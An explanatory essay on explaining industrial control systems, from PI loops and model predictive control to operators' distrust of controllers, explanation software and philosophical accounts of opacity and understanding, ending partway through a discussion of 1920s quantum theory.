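# Explaining and Delegating the Control of Machines Understood Only Through Mathematics

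## How a control system works and what explaining it involves

Control engineering makes a physical system behave as intended by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it, usually with no person in between. A thermostat controls a room's temperature this way, and engineers use the same principle to control oil refineries, power stations and the magnets of experimental fusion machines. For most of the field's history, an engineer wrote the rule that turned measurements into actions, and somebody on site could explain, at least roughly, why a valve had opened when it did. This is less often true now because some systems have so many interacting parts that only equations describe them, and engineers let neural networks control some systems, including fusion machines, even though nobody can explain in ordinary causal terms how those networks work.

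Is it acceptable to keep running a machine when no person can follow why it behaves as it does under its controls? The answer depends largely on what "follow" and "why" mean, so it helps to start with a system that nobody has trouble following.

### A heated tank

*Heated Tank* (2006), a lesson from an MIT course on process control, describes a stirred tank fed by two streams of liquid. Steam condensing in a heat exchanger warms the mixture, which then overflows to the next stage of the process. The tank, its contents and its heater make up the plant, the physical system to be controlled. The aim is to keep the outlet temperature at a chosen value, the setpoint. A sensor measures the temperature. The controller, nowadays usually a short program on a microprocessor, compares the reading with the setpoint and sends a command to the steam valve. The valve is the actuator, the device through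 which the controller acts on the plant. In this feedback loop, the valve changes the temperature, the sensor picks up the change, and the controller issues a new command.

The simplest rule for the controller is proportional control, which opens the valve in proportion to the error (the setpoint minus the reading). If the incoming liquid becomes permanently colder, the tank needs more steam permanently, but a proportional controller supplies extra steam only while there is an error. So the temperature settles a little below the setpoint. In the second edition of their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) calculate this leftover error for a sample plant. The gain sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. After the setpoint moves by one unit, a gain of 1 leaves half a unit of error, a gain of 2 leaves a third, and a gain of 5 leaves about a sixth, but at a gain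 of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

The usual cure is to add a second term that depends on the running total of past error. The result is proportional-integral control, or PI control:

u = u₀ + K ( e + (1/T) ∫ e dt )

Here e is the error, u the command to the valve, u₀ the command before any error has occurred, and K the gain. T, the integral time, sets how quickly the running total builds up. *Heated Tank* tests the rule on a controller disconnected from any plant, with K at 1, T at one minute, u₀ at 50% and the setpoint at 40% of the sensor's range. When the reading jumps to 60%, the error becomes −20%, and the proportional term immediately cuts the command from 50% to 30%. The reading stays at 60% for a minute, while the running total takes off another 20%, bringing the command down to 10%. When the reading returns to 40%, the error vanishes, but the command rises only to 30% because the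 total still contains that minute of error. In a working loop, this stored total holds the valve in its new position after the error has gone.

This kind of control is widely used in industry. In a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, cited by Åström and Murray, 97% of the regulatory controllers used PI control or its relative PID, which adds a term for how fast the error is changing. More elaborate schemes that adjust many valves together, such as model predictive control, generally run above loops like this one and send them setpoints.

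Suppose one inlet stream turns 10 degrees warmer. The outlet begins to warm, the reading rises above the setpoint, and the controller closes the valve a little. Steam pressure in the exchanger drops, so the steam condenses at a lower temperature and gives up less heat. The tank cools back to the setpoint, and the running total keeps the valve where it is for as long as the stream stays warm. According to calculations in the course notes, the outlet moves by less than one degree if K and T are well chosen, partly because the other stream dilutes the disturbance. This sequence of causes explains the whole episode without mathematics.

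### Plant, controller and loop

It does leave something out. Does the temperature glide back to the setpoint, or does it swing above and below it for a while?

After a sudden change in an inlet temperature, the tank on its own drifts to a new temperature without oscillating. With a PI controller connected, it can oscillate, because when the temperature gets back to the setpoint the controller's running total may still be holding the valve too far closed. Raising the controller's gain makes the oscillation worse in Åström and Murray's sample plant, to the point of instability, but damps it in the heated tank, at least once the combined gain around the loop is above one. The verbal explanation is the same for both plants, so the equations are needed to predict which effect a higher gain will have.

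When two systems influence each other, reasoning from cause to effect is circular, and the behaviour of the whole is often counterintuitive (Åström and Murray, 2008, first edition). The story about the tank avoids this difficulty because it follows the loop only once, and slowly.

A person who wants an explanation may therefore be asking about the plant (why does the liquid cool when the flow rises?), the controller (why did it close the valve?) or the loop (why does the temperature swing every few minutes?), and a good answer to one can be useless for another. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, encounter this problem in software that explains controllers. Such software commonly fits a simple, readable model to the controller's inputs and outputs. The model may match the controller closely at every reading but still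 steer the plant along a different path if put in charge, because a slightly different command leads to a slightly different state, which then requires a different command. So they also run the model in the loop and adjust it until the plant follows nearly the same path as it does under the controller. They test this on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled robot, which are very different from a refinery, but the problem they address is general.

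They also point out that some controllers were opaque before machine learning. Engineers have long used rigorous theory to design controllers, and many of the engineers and operators who work with them cannot understand the mathematics.

### Who is asking

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as something that makes a matter understandable to a particular group for a particular goal. If the group or the goal changes, the same words may no longer be an explanation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles that people can have around a machine-learning system, from the people who build it to the people whose data went into it. For an industrial plant, the operator, the engineer and the regulator matter most.

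The operator is the person in the control room who supervises the plant and can override the controller. Operators need to know, often within minutes, whether what the controller is doing makes sense and what to do if it doesn't. The standard tools of explainable AI are poorly suited to this because they typically score how much each input contributed to an output. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) observes that data scientists can interpret such scores, but people on a factory floor can rarely act on them. In its example, a system for monitoring worker fatigue, the analysis identified the angular velocity of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors. That may well be correct, but it doesn't tell a supervisor whether to send anyone home.

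Engineers build, tune and repair the control system, so they want to know its internal workings, which for the tank are the gain, the integral time and the equation for the liquid. Regulators have a different job. Tomsett and colleagues put them among the "examiners", who test a system's possible future outputs before anyone uses it and review its past outputs when something has gone wrong. An explanation of one afternoon's valve movements helps little with testing future outputs, which requires evidence about conditions that have not happened yet. Staff of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write a set of principles for autonomous robots in hazardous places. Under these principles, as quoted in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". Transparency and verifiability are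 separate properties, and "as possible" sets no minimum for either.

Sometimes one person has all of these needs. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort in their buildings. According to *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026), they must therefore understand why an AI system acted, override it when necessary, and account for its failures to tenants or regulators. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) suggests a sensible test for any explanation technique here, which is to ask which questions it can answer, and therefore for whom.

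### Explaining, predicting, verifying and controlling

"We should understand a machine before we run it" could mean that someone should be able to explain the machine's behaviour, predict it, verify that the machine has some property, or control the machine. People can regularly do one of these without being able to do the others.

Adding water to a boiler at first lowers the measured water level, because the cold water suppresses the bubbles that were swelling the liquid. This is a good explanation, but it isn't enough to predict how far the level will fall or for how long, or to prove that the boiler is safe. Nor does it make the boiler easy to control, since a controller that responds to a low level by adding water will at first lower the level further.

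*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on prediction without explanation. If a computer could track every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody looking at the tape would find turbulence or temperature in it. The computer would correctly predict everything the water did, but its output wouldn't explain why the water swirled.

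PI control offers a simple example of verification. Åström and Murray prove in a few lines that the integral term removes the leftover error. Suppose the command and the error both settle at constant values. A nonzero error would make the running total grow without limit, and the command would grow with it. But the command has settled, so the error must be zero. The proof assumes nothing about the plant's inner workings, which may be nonlinear and may change over time, so it doesn't explain any particular plant. It also doesn't predict when the loop will settle. More seriously, it assumes that the loop will settle, so it doesn't rule out a loop that never does, which is what an operator fears.

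A machine can be controlled without forecasts, arithmetic or proofs. A PI controller does not forecast the plant's behaviour. The centrifugal governor, an older device used on early steam engines, did not even use arithmetic. As the engine sped up, a pair of spinning weights swung outwards and a linkage closed the throttle. This held the engine at a steady speed whether or not the owner could prove anything about it.

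### Epistemic opacity

Most later work on opaque machines starts from a definition that Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave while writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of it at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if and only if X could not possibly know them all, "given the nature of X".

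Both definitions depend on who is trying to understand the process. A PI loop, for example, is opaque to an operator who has never learned what an integral is, but transparent to the engineer who tuned it. Greif stresses this dependence in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, and adds that "essentially" refers to the limits of actual knowers and not to a property of the process alone. What counts as "epistemically relevant" also varies from person to person. In Humphreys's example, one mathematician considers a step in a proof part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to matter.

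That operator lacks training, and a short course would fix that. Secrecy is another ordinary cause of opacity. A vendor may refuse to publish a controller's code that any competent engineer could read, and a contract or a court order would solve this by requiring disclosure. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) distinguishes both cases from opacity that comes from the complexity of the computation and affects every user equally.

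Size is harder to separate from opacity. A large factory may have thousands of PI loops, and probably no single person knows them all, but each is readable and a team can divide them up. Humphreys is concerned with computations so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. This is still partly a matter of size, and the boundary is blurry. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that an exact solution to equations that now need brute computation would not change how the model relates to the world. Humphreys replies that it would, because the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. So a process can be essentially opaque to humans even when there is a readable route to the same result that no one has found yet.

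Learned controllers, which engineers train instead of writing by hand, usually fall on the far side of that boundary. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, mostly weighted sums, whose weights are set by training, not by a person. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions on a plant or a simulation of one, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its weights to make higher-reward actions more likely.

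No part of such a network has to correspond to "the running total of past error" or to any other phrase an engineer would use. Someone with the full list of weights can check any single multiplication and still be in the position of Weinberg's reader with the tape. Greif reports the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. Publishing the weights helps people see how the model operates, but it may not help at all with seeing what the model represents.

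People have lived with opaque processes before. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, notes that physicists went on using simulations they could not in practice follow, and that much of what happens in a person's own brain is hidden from that person. The judgment of an experienced operator who "just knew" the boiler was about to malfunction was opaque too. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, much as people came to trust microscopes, provided that other methods independently check the results. Astronomers have time for such checks, since a second team can repeat the analysis behind an image of a black hole. A controller's command reaches the valve immediately, so any independent check has to come before the command or be quick enough to stop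 it.

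## Controllers that balance many variables at once, and why operators switch them off

The operator is one such check in most refineries and chemical plants, because the control room has a switch that turns the advanced controller off. Operators do use it, and *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) described finding these controllers shut off as common. Engineers had chosen the equations, limits and weights in those controllers, which were not neural networks.

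In many plants each actuator affects several measured quantities, so adjusting one valve to fix one reading disturbs the others. A multivariable controller adjusts all the actuators together, usually with model predictive control, or MPC. Bemporad, Ricker and Owen write in *Model Predictive Control* that MPC became popular in the 1970s in oil refineries, which often run with valves and other equipment at their limits.

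### How model predictive control works

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) illustrates model predictive control (MPC) with a greenhouse that is at 22°C and must not go above 25°C. An MPC controller has a model, a set of equations that predict how the temperature will respond to the forecast weather and to the controller's own moves. It uses the model to predict a fixed number of time steps ahead, called the prediction horizon. The model predicts that without cooling, the coming sunshine will raise the temperature to 28°C in three steps, so the controller starts cooling at 22°C. A controller that only reacts to readings would wait until the temperature passed the limit.

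The controller decides how much to cool by comparing plans with a cost function, which gives each possible sequence of moves a single number. The number rises as the plant strays from its setpoints and as the actuators work harder. Constraints rule out sequences that, for example, break the 25°C limit or open a vent further than it goes. An optimisation routine then searches for the remaining sequence with the lowest number. The controller carries out only the first move. At the next reading it discards the rest of the plan, shifts the horizon one step forward and solves the problem again, so that new measurements can correct the model's errors.

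For a plant with a linear model, Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, write the problem in roughly this form:

minimise x(N)ᵀ P x(N) + Σ [ x(k)ᵀ Q x(k) + u(k)ᵀ R u(k) ], summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

subject to x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k), with linear limits on every x(k) and u(k)

Here x(k) lists the plant's conditions k steps ahead, measured as deviations from their targets, and u(k) lists the commands. N is the horizon, and x(0) is the present state. A and B make up the model. Q and P penalize being off target, and R penalizes using the actuators.

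An engineer can read all of this and still struggle to say how the controller will behave. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) shows a controller with one actuator and one measured quantity making the same setpoint change under five values of a single weight, the penalty on moving the actuator. The weight had to change tenfold each time to produce a noticeably different response. An engineer who rejects the two most aggressive settings still has to pick a value between 10 and 1,000, largely by trial and error, and a real controller has many such weights.

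Industrial controllers usually have a second layer of optimisation, described in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021). One program picks the most profitable steady condition for the plant, and another plans the moves towards it. The first treats profit as a linear function of the moves, so its answer always lies at the limits. Human operators keep a safety margin and would find it very hard to hold a unit against five or ten limits at once, but the controller can do this continuously. When the limits on measured quantities conflict, it gives up the ones that engineers ranked lowest. The controller on one unit at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 108 variables.

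### A correct move that looks like a mistake

Forbes and colleagues describe a much smaller case from a paper machine. Steam dries the paper in successive dryer sections. The machine measures moisture at the size press, partway along, and again at the reel, where the finished paper is wound. One loop can control moisture at the size press by adjusting steam pressure in dryer section 4, and a separate loop can control moisture at the reel by adjusting steam pressure in section 5.

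Then a disturbance pushes both moistures off target. The first loop brings the moisture at the size press back to its setpoint. The second raises the steam in section 5 until it reaches its upper limit, and the moisture at the reel stays off target. An MPC controller in the same situation lets the moisture at the size press fall below its setpoint, which brings the reel closer to its target. Forbes and colleagues write that some operators see at once what has happened, but many do not. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted.

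An illustrative version with invented numbers shows why the odd move is the better one. Let y₁ and y₂ be the amounts by which the moistures at the size press and the reel exceed their setpoints, and let u₁ and u₂ be the extra steam in sections 4 and 5:

y₁ = 1 − u₁

y₂ = 2 − 0.5u₁ − u₂, with u₂ at most 1

Steam in section 4 dries the paper at both points, and steam in section 5 dries it only at the reel. With separate loops, the first loop raises u₁ to 1, which brings y₁ to zero but leaves y₂, the excess at the reel, at 1.5. The second loop then raises u₂ to its limit of 1, which lowers y₂ only to 0.5.

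A single controller that minimises y₁² + y₂² also sets u₂ to 1, and then sets u₁ to minimise (1 − u₁)² + (1 − 0.5u₁)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.5u₁ = 3, so u₁ = 1.2. The errors become −0.2 and 0.4, and the sum of squares falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Anyone watching only y₁ sees the controller move the reading off target when it could have held it there exactly.

"Better" here means better by a cost function that people chose. If the engineer had weighted errors at the size press four times as heavily, u₁ would have been about 1.06, very close to what the separate loops produce. So an operator who dislikes the move may understand it but disagree with the weights.

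### The controller as a table

For linear models, all of the controller's answers can be worked out in advance, which might seem to make it readable. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, showed that the solution is piecewise linear and continuous. The possible states of the plant divide into regions, and within each region the commands follow one fixed linear rule. The controller becomes a table in which it looks up the plant's current region and finds the rule to apply. Engineers call this explicit MPC, and its original purpose was speed. Bemporad (2000), in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, expected it to bring MPC to small, fast systems.

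The paper-machine example has a table with two rows. The symbols d₁ and d₂ stand for the excess moistures before any correction, which were 1 and 2 above.

| Region | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₂ − 0.5d₁ ≤ 1 (section 5 has enough steam) | d₁ | d₂ − 0.5d₁ |
| d₂ − 0.5d₁ > 1 (section 5 is at its limit) | 0.8d₁ + 0.4(d₂ − 1) | 1 |

In the first row, u₁ depends only on the size press, but in the second it also depends on the reel. An operator who has watched the first rule for months will one day see section 4 respond to the reel for the first time, although nobody has touched the controller. Oil & Gas Journal warned more generally that a controller's behaviour can change significantly when the set of limits in force changes.

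A table with two rows is easy to read, but larger problems can need far more. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) explains that each combination of limits in force may need its own rule, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem or the length of the horizon. Suppose each of two actuators can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. That makes nine combinations for one time step and about 3.5 billion for a plan of ten steps. Most of these never occur in practice, but the number of regions still grows quickly. In *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021), a motor controller needed 13 regions for a horizon of two steps and 59 for three, and anything longer did not fit in the chip's memory. Two steps worked almost as well as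 three. For a chain of vehicles joined by springs and dampers, *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) reports that the standard table grows explosively at a horizon of ten or with more than three vehicles. Tøndel and Johansen were already looking for ways to shrink these tables in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control* (2002), published the same year as Bemporad and Morari's paper.

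Karg and Lucia's own remedy is a neural network. They prove that networks built from a very simple unit, which outputs either a weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger, can represent any explicit MPC law exactly, and they calculate how large the networks must be. For the paper machine one unit is enough:

h = max(0, d₂ − 0.5d₁ − 1)

u₁ = d₁ + 0.4h

u₂ = d₂ − 0.5d₁ − h

The number h has a plain meaning, the steam that section 5 would need beyond its limit. The optimisation problem, the table and the network give the same commands for every disturbance, and at this size all three are readable. With thousands of regions or units, the table is about as hard to follow as the network. Controllers that engineers specify by hand therefore already have much of the trouble that people associate with neural networks.

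### Why operators switch it off

When an operator turns MPC off, the PI loops beneath it keep running and the operator chooses their setpoints instead, so switching off is easy and usually safe. The operator also returns to a familiar kind of control. Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues (2016) say in *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* that operators widely accept simple loops because cause and effect are clear.

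Forbes and colleagues, who worked at the control supplier Honeywell, the oil company Saudi Aramco and a university, warn of two problems that arise when operators do not trust or understand an MPC controller. Some operators turn it off whenever they don't understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem in the plant. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, describe another source of confusion that has little to do with mathematics. The controller may make a move upstream because of a limit downstream, and the upstream operator may not readily see the connection.

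Operators often switch controllers off for reasons unrelated to confusion. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant, lists many sound ones. The controller may lack a limit that matters to the people running the unit, or it may be poorly tuned. Its model may have been wrong from the start, or the plant may have changed since. The controller may also not make the operator's job any easier. Boder thinks it reasonable, too, for operators to turn off a scheme that nobody has taught them to use. By contrast, *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) mentions operators who drift back to old habits, and plants that disabled controllers after incidents the controllers did not cause.

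Operators in the control room can't easily tell these cases apart. Suppose steam in section 4 of the illustrative paper machine had no effect on the reel, and the 0.5 in the model was an error. The controller would make the same first move to 1.2 and spoil the first reading for no benefit, and the trace of y₁ would look the same as before. An operator who switched the controller off would be right in this case, but wrong if the model were correct. A remedy that only persuades operators to leave the controller on would therefore sometimes do harm.

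Operators can also leave the controller on but tighten its limits until it can hardly adjust anything. Boder calls this clamping and says it is the problem he has seen most often. At one refinery, where the optimiser on a catalytic cracking unit had been off for quite a while, he found that operators had gradually clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, leaving almost nothing to optimise. On the illustrative paper machine, an operator who dislikes the overshoot and caps u₁ at 1 gets back the errors of 0 and 0.5, even though the controller is still officially on.

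People set some clamps for good reasons, such as a faulty instrument, and then forget them. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that each wrongly clamped variable leaves the controller one fewer way to reach its targets, which can force it into undesirable moves such as cutting the feed to the whole unit. Distrust can therefore lead to clamping, which leads to stranger moves and presumably more distrust.

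There is little good data on how often operators switch these controllers off. A 2006 Oil & Gas Journal article cites a survey reported by Shell, in which advanced controllers ran 86% of the time, and a study of ethylene plants, in which they ran 77% of the time. The article also estimates that a quarter of model predictive control (MPC) applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years when support is inadequate and nobody monitors them. These figures are twenty years old, and they don't separate operators' confusion from sticky valves, bad sensors and the departure of engineers. They show that switching off was a real problem, but not how much of it better explanations could have prevented. Ranjan and Kaisare (2020), in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, noted that few studies had tried to quantify operators' difficulties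 with MPC.

### Displays, smaller controllers and training

The best-known early attempt at a remedy was a better screen. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) analysed the mental work of running an MPC controller and found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively support it. The paper presented a replacement and argued that a good interface can improve people's understanding of the automation. This was a design case study based on operators' actual tasks, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of operators with and without the new screen. Almost two decades later, industry contacts told Elnawawi and colleagues that plants had not adopted the new screen as widely as expected.

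Their own tools mostly help engineers find out afterwards why a controller did something. The main one is a chart with a row for each variable and a column for each moment. Colours show whether the variable was free, at its upper limit or at its lower limit. The user removes every row whose colour never changed during the incident, and software groups the remaining rows by similarity.

They tried it on the Burnaby cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products on a hot, flowing powder of catalyst. For about 14 hours, the target for the temperature at the outlet of the riser, where the reaction takes place, kept dropping from its usual upper limit. The chart showed that this happened when the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, the vessel that renews the catalyst, was at its own limit. Plant engineers explained why. During an upset, the unit had needed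 a larger pressure drop across the valve that returns catalyst to the riser. If that pressure drop falls too low, hydrocarbons can flow backwards into the regenerator and may explode. The controller had exhausted its usual means of raising the pressure drop, so it could only adjust the riser temperature or the feed rate. The costs that engineers had set at the design stage made temperature the next choice. As with the paper machine, but at industrial scale, a move that looked like lost production was protecting the unit.

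In their other case, a sudden cut in the feed rate, the method reduced 108 variables to about 30 possible causes. The evidence from people is limited here too, because Elnawawi and colleagues collected informal feedback from plant engineers and say they did not run a formal usability study. Both cases are past incidents, and interpreting the chart still required someone who knew the unit well.

An easier approach is to build simpler controllers. Forbes and colleagues list the advantages of splitting one large MPC controller into several small ones. People can judge each one more easily, there are fewer models to check when something goes wrong, and an operator can turn one off and leave the rest running. Boder also favors smaller controllers, because operators tend to switch off a whole controller when one part of it works badly. The drawback is that no single controller coordinates the entire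 process.

Many practitioners also choose to keep the models simple, giving up some performance to make them easier to understand. The usual model describes each relationship with just a gain (how far the reading eventually moves), a delay and a time constant (how quickly it gets there). Someone who isn't a control specialist can judge whether those values are plausible, which most people can't do with a more elaborate model. Forbes and colleagues accept a slightly worse fit in return for fewer large mistakes.

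Training operators may also help. At Saudi Aramco, which ran more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of MPC where operators had attended basic training and talked regularly with engineers. Most of the other remedies lack such evidence from real operators in real plants. But Forbes and colleagues give no figures, and well-run sites may be good at both training and maintenance. Boder describes a stricter policy at a few sites, where operators can switch the controller on or off but cannot change most of its limits. This prevents clamping and forces engineers to deal with the real problem when an operator switches the controller off.

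### Software that explains the moves

Since 2024 several groups have applied explanation methods from machine learning to MPC. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, trained a neural network to copy an MPC controller on one simulated reactor, then scored how much each input contributed to the copy's output. When the feed's concentration changed, it correctly got the largest score. They say the results match operators' understanding of the process, but no operators took part. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, dropped the copy because it can lose critical information, and proposed applying the scores directly to the controller. They chose a reactor and a standard simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman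 process, as demonstrations and described no trial with operators. *ExAMPC* (2025) demonstrates an explainable monitor for MPC on autonomous driving and racing, not on an industrial plant.

On the illustrative paper machine, scores of this kind could show that moisture at the reel contributed to the extra steam in section 4, but they would not show that section 5 had reached its limit, which is what the operator needs to know.

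*Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, which Naagarajan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes software that tries to supply that reason. The software reads the multiplier that the optimisation attaches to each limit, which measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser. In the paper-machine example, the multiplier on u₂'s limit is 0.8, so a small amount δ of extra steam would cut the cost by about 0.8δ. A limit that isn't restricting anything has a multiplier of zero. The software combines the multipliers with a map of the plant's physical relationships and with patterns in past data. It also solves the problem again to check whether the plant would break a limit without the move. A language model then turns the result into sentences.

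In one example, a greenhouse heater came on at 05:30. LIME, a common scoring method, attributed this to low temperatures inside and outside. The new software's explanation was that the forecast was for 5°C outside with no sun, and that without heating, the greenhouse would fall to 17.5°C by 10:30, below its 18°C minimum. This explanation is much better, and an operator could check it against the forecast.

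The overall results are more modest. Naagarajan and colleagues scored each explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human-written answer. On the greenhouse, the new software averaged 0.478 and LIME 0.311. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the averages were closer, at 0.406 and 0.356, and removing the patterns from past data slightly improved the new software's score. They report that two or three days of tuning for a particular plant can raise accuracy to about 0.88. The method needs access to the optimisation problem and its limits, so it does not yet work on learned controllers without them.

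Unlike the 2024 tools, this one was evaluated by human experts. They gave 155 ratings, averaging 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness, and agreed with each other only weakly. Rating an explanation is different from using it to run a plant, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave to future work whether operators make better decisions with these explanations or merely rely on the controller more.

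Researchers have been able to study this in the laboratory for some time. In 2016, Lindscheid and colleagues built a simulated chemical process with a mock control room to study operators' trust in MPC. Ranjan and Kaisare's simulated plant has two reactors, a separator and nine control valves, and it records every keystroke and mouse movement as a person works with the controller and handles faults. It shows the controller's actions in a table, a format that Guerlain and colleagues had found inadequate 18 years earlier.

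## What an explanation can be when the only description is mathematical

Naagarajan and colleagues' software could explain the greenhouse heater in a sentence because an operator can easily picture a cold, dark morning. Other facts about control follow from equations and don't correspond to anything an operator can picture. An engineer can prove these facts and rely on them without being able to say which valve did what. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such facts explain anything, mostly because they disagree about what an explanation has to do for the person who receives it.

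### Causes and interventions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines causes and explanations in terms of interventions. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X, and X is a cause of Y if some such change would alter Y. A good explanation lets a person answer a range of what-if questions, such as what Y would have been if X had been larger. A single equation can be used to answer many such questions, so a description written entirely in equations can still be a causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* treats Halley's comet as an easy case. Mathematics helps to explain why the comet returns about every 75 years, but it does so by representing causes.

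Interventions matter in a control room because a working feedback loop hides causes from anyone who only watches. In a year's log from the heated tank, the steam valve moves a lot and the outlet temperature hardly changes, as if steam had no effect on it. To see the effect, an operator has to switch the loop to manual, open the valve a few percent and wait. With the loop on, the question "what if the valve had been 5% further open at noon?" has two answers, depending on whether the controller is allowed to correct the change afterwards.

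Woodward's account concerns the information an explanation contains. A person may have all of that information and still not see what follows from it, which happens easily once a plant has two actuators.

### Directions that match no valve

A distillation column separates a lighter liquid from a heavier one by boiling the mixture. The lighter liquid leaves mostly at the top and the heavier one mostly at the bottom. Let y₁ and y₂ be the changes in the lighter liquid's share of the top and bottom products. The operator can return more condensed liquid to the top of the column (u₁) or cut the boiling at the bottom (u₂). Either move leaves more of the lighter liquid in both products. With invented numbers:

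y₁ = u₁ + 0.9u₂

y₂ = 0.9u₁ + u₂

Engineers collect the four coefficients in a response matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Someone who tests the two actuators one at a time sees nothing odd, because each raises both readings by similar amounts. Raising both readings by 1 takes about 0.53 of each input. But making both products purer means raising y₁ by 1 and lowering y₂ by 1, which takes inputs 19 times as large, u₁ = +10 and u₂ = −10.

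The matrix has two singular values, 1.9 and 0.1, which are the largest and smallest factors by which the plant scales a combined move. If an engineer plots every move of size 1 as a circle, the plant's responses form a thin ellipse that reaches 1.9 from its centre along one axis and 0.1 along the other. The two readings move together along the long axis and apart along the short one.

Even raising y₁ by 1 while leaving y₂ alone involves the weak direction. The controller must set u₁ to about 5.26 and u₂ to about −4.74, two large moves that nearly cancel. The weak direction also magnifies small errors. If the first actuator delivers 10% more than the controller commands, an attempt to raise both readings by 1 moves each about 5% too far. But when the controller tries to raise y₁ by 1 and lower y₂ by 1, y₁ rises by 2 and y₂ falls by only 0.1.

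All of this happens because the plant responds strongly to one combination of inputs and weakly to another, and no true statement about a single valve can replace that explanation. In this example, a chemical engineer can at least give the weak combination a physical meaning. More liquid flows down the column and more vapour rises through it, while the quantities of product stay about the same, so the column separates the products more fully. In other plants, the combinations can be harder to interpret. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields, each actuator also affects several quantities. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) reports that a shape controller on JET, a large European tokamak, used a singular value decomposition of the plasma's response to choose combinations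 of the gaps between plasma and wall. A weighted sum of several gaps is a suitable quantity to control, but it is unlikely to have an everyday name.

The four coefficients are enough to answer every what-if question about where the column settles. By Woodward's standard, the causal explanation was therefore complete once somebody had tested both actuators, yet the +10 and −10 are still surprising.

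### Seeing consequences without calculating

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) offers a criterion that accounts for the surprise. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. By this criterion, the bare matrix is unintelligible to most people, whereas "strong together, weak apart" is intelligible, although both contain much the same information. Someone who knows the second description can immediately see which setpoint changes will take a lot of control effort. Weinberg's mountain of computer tape does not meet the criterion, however accurate it is.

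The context includes the skills of the people involved. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt's later book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* argues that physicists have valued different qualities in theories and that their skills determined which qualities helped them. So a column can be intelligible to an engineer who has used singular values for years and unintelligible to an experienced operator, without either being wrong about it.

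Physicists quarrelled over this in the 1920s. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up trying to describe the paths of electrons inside atoms. With Max Born and Pascual Jordan, he built a theory from arrays of numbers tied to measurable things, such as the frequencies of the light that atoms emit. The next year Erwin Schrödinger published a theory of waves that obeyed a differential equation, a kind of mathematics physicists already knew well. The two theories gave the same energy levels for hydrogen, and Schrödinger soon argued that they were mathematically equivalent, but the quarrel continued. Schrödinger wrote that Heisenberg's theory had repelled him with its algebra and its lack of anything to visualise. Heisenberg wrote to Wolfgang Pauli that Schrödinger's talk of visualisation was rubbish.

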